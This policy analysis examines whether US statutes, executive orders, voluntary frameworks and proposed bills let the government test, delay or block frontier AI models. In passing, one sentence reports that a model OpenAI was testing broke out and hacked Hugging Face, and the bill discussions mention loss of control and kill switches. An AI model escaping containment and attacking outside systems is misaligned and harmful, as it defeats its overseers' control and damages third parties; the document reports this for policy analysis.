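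The government could also avoid that regulation by relying on its allocation power, which the statute lets the President use on conditions he sets. Rozenshtein thinks this language slightly favors the government, although he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who sees no "slam dunk" for either side. The history of the allocation power weighs against the government. Officials have used it to share out scarce resources, and the Pentagon had other suppliers, since several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and xAI had done so for classified work.

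An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have maintained that the government can make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker answers that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

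Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI had only the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural statute, whereas the DPA expressly grants powers of compulsion. A court might still be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its product. It could also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

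Baker's reading would also limit a government that wanted safer models. If Title I does not let the Pentagon order a company to train safeguards out of a model, it probably does not let Commerce order a company to add safeguards through training either. For example, Commerce would have struggled to use the DPA to demand the new classifier that Anthropic built in June.

Hegseth never issued the DPA order. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its technology was essential to national defense. Because wilful disobedience is a crime, a company that received a DPA order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want because they might have the power to compel it. Anthropic did not give in to the threat, but a company more dependent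 on military contracts might have.

### Whether the Act could make a company stop

Hegseth wanted a developer to supply more, but a government that fears a model wants the developer to hold back, and Title I does not directly address that. The Institute for Law & AI suggests two ways to use it for that purpose. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or they could order a company that fails the conditions to put other work ahead of frontier models. The institute says this would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before, and thinks it unlikely.

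There is some precedent for using allocation to restrict private activity. Rationing copper limited what civilian factories could make, and FEMA's mask rule was a small licensing regime, since it forbade exports without permission. Under federal guidance, agencies may also use Title I to protect against terrorism and cyberattacks. So the critics of Biden's order went too far when they said the Act has nothing to do with restriction.

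But in both cases officials kept a scarce good from one user so that another could have it. Congress wrote that purpose into section 101(b), which lets the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced chips might pass that test, but a model that officials consider too dangerous to release would not, because it is not scarce.

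Priority orders have a different weakness. The Pentagon could fill a developer's data centres with priority work and so delay its next training run, but it would have to need that work and pay for it. It could not recall a released model this way. It also could not stop a developer from publishing weights, because uploading a file takes almost no computing capacity. At most, Title I could slow training by controlling chips and data centres.

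### The December 11 deadline and the bill to change the Act

Most DPA powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap funding law, according to the text in the Congressional Record. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. It became law on September 2. The administration has kept using the Act since. On October 22 Trump said he would invoke it to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

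As of early December, the Act is in force but within days of expiring. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. If it lapsed again, the government would lose Title I and the section 705 power to demand information. A few provisions do not expire, including section 708 on voluntary agreements, so developers could still coordinate with the President's approval.

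The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the expiring powers until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill would strike "or appropriate" from the President's main Title I power, so he would have to deem an order necessary for national defense. Whether the Pentagon could buy from another supplier would then matter more in a dispute like Anthropic's.

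The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency for some uses of Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a limit on the whole title. The text of U.S. Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests a narrower limit, because it puts the condition in section 101(b), which covers control of civilian markets. On that reading, the President could require Anthropic to fill Pentagon orders first without an emergency, but would need one to ration chips among private companies. The rationing could last a year, with an extension of up to 180 days.

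Other changes favour the government. Agencies could waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. If that category includes AI models, a developer could lose its right under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) to reject orders. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, still trivial for a frontier developer. The bill would also keep any government shareholding acquired under Title III below 15 percent. None of these changes would let the government block a release.

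### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. To use it, the President must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or one of its nationals.

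This solves the problem that troubled Commerce in June, because when Anthropic sells a subscription to an architect in Paris, it makes a transaction with a foreign national whether or not an export has taken place. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the President could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Such a rule could work much like a licensing regime for commercial releases.

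The foreign-interest requirement leaves the same gap as export controls, since the statute gives the President no evident power over domestic training, misuse by Americans or accidents in a developer's laboratory.

Biden relied on this statute for another part of Executive Order 14110. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud-computing companies verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a model capable of serious cyberattacks. The legal basis was an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. This use was less controversial than the reporting duty under the DPA, probably because the foreign connection was obvious.

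For a chatbot, the main obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which bars even indirect regulation of informational materials in any format. A chatbot's written answer looks like information in the ordinary sense. Congress also exempted personal communications. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because the restrictions probably violated these exemptions.

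The government could point out that the Treasury's sanctions regulations have long limited the exemption to works that already exist when the parties make their deal, while a model writes its answer only after the user asks. It could also point out that some models operate a customer's computer, which is a service and harder to call informational material than an essay or a film.

It is also unsettled whether model weights count as informational. The government has a better argument that they do not, because people cannot read weights, which serve only as instructions to a computer. As with export controls, the statute probably gives the President stronger authority over weights sent abroad than over a conversation with a model in California.

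On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the President's power under the statute to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a use of the major questions doctrine that would count against a broad DPA order, but only three of the six justices in the majority, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on that doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

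The ruling weakens the legal case for an AI order less than the case for tariffs. A President who barred foreigners from using a model would rely on the statute's word "prohibit" and would not need a broad reading of "regulate". His case would be weaker if he charged a fee for permission to serve foreign customers, because a court might see the fee as another tax that Congress had not approved.

### The Communications Act and the Invention Secrecy Act

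Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over certain electronic equipment in a war or national emergency. It covers radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a set range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could arguably cover most of the computers in data centres, but no President has used the power in this way and the institute does not expect one to. The navigation requirement is a serious problem for the argument because AI chips do not guide aircraft. Congress added that requirement in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers might find their targets by following radio signals.

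Section 606(d) fits the technology better, because it lets the President close facilities for wire communication, and data centres reach their customers through cables. But it applies only in a state or threat of war involving the United States. Even then, the President could cut off remote access to a model but would have no clear power over training inside the building.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. The Patent Office then withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. It can renew the order each year. Violating the order is a crime, but the inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order.

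The Invention Secrecy Act is one of the few laws that let officials stop an American from revealing privately developed technology to other Americans, which makes it an attractive model for controlling dangerous AI research. However, it applies only when someone files a patent application. A developer that found a more efficient way to train models could keep the method as a trade secret instead. Companies do not normally try to patent a finished model's weights, so the Act would give the government no practical way to prevent the weights' release.

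## The view that government review should stay voluntary

None of these statutes clearly lets the government test a model before release, or delay its release, when the developer, servers and customers are all American. Some lawyers and policy analysts conclude that the government should ask developers to cooperate. They expect developers to agree in most cases and think compulsory licensing would do more harm than good.

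### Testing by consent

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that government review should stay voluntary. The paper appeared in May, while the White House was considering a system that would give it "first access" to models with strong cyber capabilities. They found no statute that would let the President demand this access. They thought courts would probably reject the interpretations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act that such a demand would require. They examined the Defense Production Act (DPA) at more length, and saw its Title VII power to gather information as an aid to administering the rest of the act. On their reading, the government could use that power to look for weak points in a supply chain, but not to demand the model itself.

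Their reading would still allow a reporting duty like Biden's. Compelled vetting goes further, because the company must hand over its product for officials to test. The government could answer that Title VII also covers inspecting a company's property and that testing a model is a kind of inspection, though this would be a new use of the power.

Ball and Frazier propose that a developer give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI finds that the model would expose critical infrastructure or local governments to attack, it tells CISA. CISA's director then decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the Homeland Security Act's condition for drawing on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund can pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection for both private companies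 and public bodies.

Under this plan, the testing gives likely victims time to prepare, but nobody blocks the model. Likely victims lack that time now because developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before anyone else. Ball and Frazier cite the British AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours.

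The weakest step in the plan is CISA's release of the money. Ball and Frazier argue that mass release of such a model would probably count as a significant incident because of the economic harm. But the statute also requires the incident to be specific and imminent, and a test showing that a model can break into networks doesn't reveal an attacker, target or date. CISA might have to wait for signs of an attack, and would then lose the head start.

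Ball and Frazier think companies would agree because none wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, especially just before an election. They also expect companies to see cooperation as the best way to avoid a mandatory regime. In return, CISA would have to prevent leaks of what it learned.

Free-market think tanks object to compulsion more generally. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute credits America's lead in AI to innovation, not precautionary regulation. He is uneasy even about a voluntary scheme if officials choose which models count as "frontier" and which companies count as trusted. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was glad Trump's June order was voluntary but worried that it was vague.

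The broader argument against licensing is that it risks delay, error and favouritism. A month's wait is expensive when a model may lead the market for only a few months. Officials who wrongly hold back a model also keep it from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and an official who can approve models can favour friends. These are good reasons to keep review short and narrow, but they support voluntary review only if companies can really refuse, because a developer that feels unable to refuse faces the same problems.

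### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

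The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. Other parts of the order suggest who these partners might be. They direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models for defense, and they create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

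The order is therefore close to what Ball and Frazier wanted, with two important differences. It makes the NSA the judge instead of CAISI, and its benchmark is classified, whereas they wanted publicly disclosed evaluations.

In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath points out that the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could share a model with the government for 30 days and then with a chosen group of companies for many months, and might never release it to the public.

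The order also disclaims any intention to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. It does not stop an agency from using other powers, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' legal authority. Commerce's export order against Anthropic ten days later was at odds with the spirit of the disclaimer but did not breach it. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt coerced would have to base its lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution.

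Industry lobbyists noticed that a later administration could easily build on the order. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter review period a minor win for the industry but said companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a similar point approvingly, arguing that the order creates the government benchmark a mandatory regime would need to identify when a model has become dangerous.

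### The GPT-5.6 delay and the unpublished framework

Before the framework was ready, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it had planned to open to everyone on June 26. OpenAI complied, giving the model only to a small group of partners and telling officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request therefore delayed general release by at least 12 days.

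On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune (2026) found that the administration did not plan to publish the framework's thresholds or which models it covered, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. A developer that had not attended the meeting could not tell whether the framework would cover its next model.

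By mid-October Conner was still asking who had seen the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before and after release.

It makes sense for the NSA to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn what worries the agency most. But those risks don't justify hiding the time limits, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, or the way a company can object to a decision.

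### What the September accord commits anyone to

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

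Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and are meant to stop the model from hacking into other systems.
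- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Unlike Executive Order 14409, these promises cover biological and chemical threats and apply while a model is still in training. But none of the four layers gives officials access to a model, requires a company to stop at a given level of capability, or makes it publish the findings of the auditor, who reports to the company's board.

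Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord itself includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

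Consumer-protection law might give the promises some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit. But it would be punishing only the false claim, so a company that honestly reported a failed audit could carry on.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises one of these questions when she asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the gap she identifies is real. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as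 accountants have had with large corporate clients.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner makes the most detailed case that the system is voluntary in name only. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but points out that officials now set the standard for a covered model, help decide who gets early access to one, and have told one company when it could launch. Every developer also saw what Commerce did to Anthropic in June. Kessler's later remark about the "tools at our disposal" supports this argument.

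Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, said the order established a de facto involuntary licensing regime. TechTarget raised a related concern that a developer bidding for a federal contract may not feel free to refuse a federal test.

A formal licensing regime would normally have published standards, written reasons and a route of appeal, and the present arrangement has none of these in public view. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the President's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect,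 and a company that depended on officials for its next launch would have little reason to complain.

Heath, who wrote before the export order, worried instead that the leading developers are willing partners who help write the rules, get the government's endorsement as trusted companies, and make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. The companies under review most need a right of appeal if Conner is right, but the companies left outside need it more if Heath is. Both can be right, since OpenAI disliked the delay to GPT-5.6 but may still benefit from a system that its smaller rivals cannot see.

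Defenders of voluntary review can reply that a true licensing regime makes it unlawful to act without permission. OpenAI would have broken no licensing law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Commerce could have responded with an export order, but its authority to do so was doubtful. A compulsory regime would also leave many of the same officials in charge, with firmer powers. Heath himself thinks making the process mandatory would further entrench the large firms. On this view, the government should publish the framework and leave it voluntary.

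The reply is right about the law but understates what a company risks by refusing. Anthropic disputed the evidence against Fable 5 but still obeyed the June order. For a hosted model that is ready to launch, a request backed by the threat of such an order works much like a licence requirement. Ball and Frazier also expected companies to cooperate under pressure, but mainly from the prospect of a mandatory regime and public blame for an attack. Commerce can send a letter in an afternoon, much faster than Congress could debate and pass a new law to bind companies.

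Publishing the framework would address some of Conner's complaints, but it would not let a company appeal a restriction. He wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model, whichever legal power it uses.

### Open-weight models

Executive Order 14409 has no separate rule for open-weight models. Its disclaimer mentions the "publication" of models as well as their release, so section 3 does not authorise a permit requirement for posting weights online. The unpublished framework may treat open-weight models differently.

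Voluntary review suits open-weight models badly. When CAISI finds a problem in a hosted model, the developer can add a filter and launch anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that this approach will never work for open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards out and restore abilities that the developer removed. If a review finds a dangerous capability, officials may therefore have nothing useful to request except that the company keep the weights private, which amounts to a ban for a company whose business depends on publishing them.

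The accord has a similar weakness, because companies can monitor models on their own servers but not copies that people have downloaded. Neither arrangement binds Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models Americans can download. A voluntary American system could delay a domestic open-weight release while a foreign model with similar abilities is already available.

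### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the NSA made an informal request about a different kind of activity. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and had told the government about them. The agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026).

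The companies' response, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. These steps protect the secrets the NSA cares about and shield the companies from blame. The statement leaves open whether they have privately agreed to anything more.

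The request quickly raised the issue with both companies, without a public rule or a finding against either. It did not produce a public commitment to stop and placed no duty on anyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

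OpenAI had complied in June when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The result was probably different partly because the government had just shown it could use export law to shut down a released model. It has no comparable power over research that American staff do on American computers. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that whether a developer agrees depends partly on what the government could do if the developer refused.

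## The view that Congress should create a mandatory regime

Under voluntary review, officials have no sure way to stop a dangerous model, nor do developers have one to contest a bad decision. Supporters of a federal statute think Congress could address both problems in one law that gives officials the power to stop a model and sets limits on that power.

### The case for a statute

The most direct argument is that the executive branch lacks clear authority for a compulsory regime. Rozenshtein, Ball and Frazier covered the reasons in a Lawfare discussion of the administration's plans to vet models. Rasser writes in War on the Rocks that if courts apply the major questions doctrine to AI, only clear authorisation from Congress will support a lasting system. With such a statute, an order against a developer would fall in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest.

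A statute is also harder to abandon than an executive order. In May, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory authority. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that even this order "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". To change a rule made under a statute, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, which gives smaller companies a chance to object.

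Lutnick did not explain why he blocked Fable 5, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. If the law required a written finding under a published standard, a judge could compare the finding with the evidence, and a rival company could see whether officials had treated both companies alike. Political appointees would still make the finding, so some risk of favouritism would remain, but favouritism would be easier to detect.

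Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues on more practical grounds that if AI becomes a serious security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, and that no agency can acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months. Bullock would therefore have Congress create the office and its rulemaking powers now, even under a Commerce Secretary who has shown little interest in AI safety, so that they exist when a President wants to use them.

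The main objection is that Congress may write the wrong rules and then be slow to correct them. Amodei himself held a version of this view in 2023 and 2024, when he thought a law written before the risks were clear would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws.

### Amodei's proposal and the developers' interests

By June 2026 Amodei had changed his mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, he argued that Mythos had shown the risks to be real and that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Two days later, Commerce issued its order against his company.

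Amodei proposed that a qualified outside evaluator test every model above a set level of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable based on that assessment. He would limit this power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He also expects that AI may later resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules.

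Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a policy framework that is less strict than aircraft certification. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Under the framework, a developer would engage an evaluator regularly but would not need permission for each release. The agency could act if the developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

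The framework offers several limits on the agency, which lawmakers could adopt separately or together. One would require the agency to ask a court for any remedy, with provisional measures in urgent cases. Another would stop it from acting on its own view of the risk, and a third would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These limits would have helped Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in March. They would also weaken the regulator. For example, if a careless evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had found, an agency barred from acting on its own view could do nothing unless it could fault the evaluator's qualifications, time or access.

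Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its dominance. The framework partly addresses this concern by exempting any developer with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a power to restrict models after release suits companies that keep their weights on their own servers, as Anthropic does, better than those that publish them.

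OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, and that policymakers would have to build most of what the plan needs to work. Both companies want federal rules, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a launch. A developer's support for "regulation" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies which powers the government should have.

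### The proposals in Congress

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covers the workforce and national competitiveness as well as safety, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). On July 23 they introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more cosponsors from each party, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

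The sponsors also changed the draft's substance. Bullock had found that the draft would penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but might not require the developer to act on a bad audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a power to issue emergency orders. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The sponsors left out the draft's whistleblower section, which Bullock had considered too weak.

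The oldest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The newest in the table is a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The terms listed for it come from a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

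| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Agency | Power to test, block or recall | Penalties | Appeal and state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Tests models and can demand code, data and weights; bars release by developers that do not take part | At least $1 million a day | No provision on either |
| Great American draft | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | CAISI | Requires disclosure and outside audits; no clear power to act on a bad audit | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Overrides state laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
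| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Commerce Department | Requires disclosure and outside audits; can suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; up to 10 years in prison for wilful defiance | Review in Washington's federal district court; overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
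| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; power to block unsafe releases | No text published | Challenge in federal court; overrides state laws |

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill days after OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The switch matters because a shutdown order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law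 covered. A company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because it would place evaluators inside the companies and let a federal office limit how fast capabilities grow.

The compute threshold is a weakness in both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two bills, and warns that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold but allows only increases, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover any dangerous models trained below it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

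### A hospital-hacking model under two bills

Suppose one of the largest American developers has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and plans to launch it on June 1. The model will run on the company's own servers. In tests, it finds previously unknown flaws in hospital software and takes over whole networks, and its safeguards are easy to bypass.

**Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill**, the developer would have had to cooperate with the Energy Department from the start of the training run. The department could demand the weights and have its own testers attack the safeguards. It would then give the company a formal report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them. If the company had cooperated, it could read the report and still launch on June 1. The bill would make release conditional on taking part in the programme, but would not require the company to pass a test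 or wait for the results.

The Energy Secretary could delay the launch by repeatedly requesting more material, since the company may not release the model while a valid request goes unanswered. That would pressure the developer without any finding that the model was dangerous, and the bill gives the company no special route of appeal. The programme seems intended mainly to gather evidence. It would end after seven years, and within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

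**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the largest developers would have to hire a private auditor, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safeguards at least every six months. If the auditor concluded in early May that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

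The Secretary would first need to make a preliminary determination that the release presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". For the hospital model, that means a foreseeable and material risk that the model would help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk, not the harm, so on a literal reading the Secretary would not need to know of any planned attack.

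The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary found in writing that there was no time. If the Secretary then served a provisional order on May 10, it would take effect at once and block the June 1 launch. The developer would have until May 20 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The Secretary would have to prove the case, but could appoint the hearing officer.

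The provisional order would lapse by June 24 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, supported by a written statement of facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in court in Washington, where a judge could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. It would have a much better chance of success than under export-control law. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. An order as short as the one that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days would therefore end before a judge could review the evidence for it.

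The dispute over Fable 5 would also be hard to resolve under the bill's definitions. The risk must come from assistance that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that Fable 5's assistance fails this test because weaker models already on the market found the same flaws. The government could reply that a separate exclusion for public information covers only information from sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that the bill regulates, and that Congress therefore did not want one dangerous model to excuse another.

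The FRONTIER Act would fill the largest gap in existing law by letting the Secretary suspend a training run or a model's internal use even when no foreign person or export is involved. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it could not retrieve weights that outsiders had already downloaded.

In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order like the one in June, and perhaps over an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. Commerce might try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence. The court would then decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

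### The dispute over state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law also requires outside audits. Not all of these laws have taken effect. Supporters of a federal override want one set of rules for companies that sell nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state measures have failed, while the modest ones, which mirror industry practice, have become law and could serve as a blueprint for Congress.

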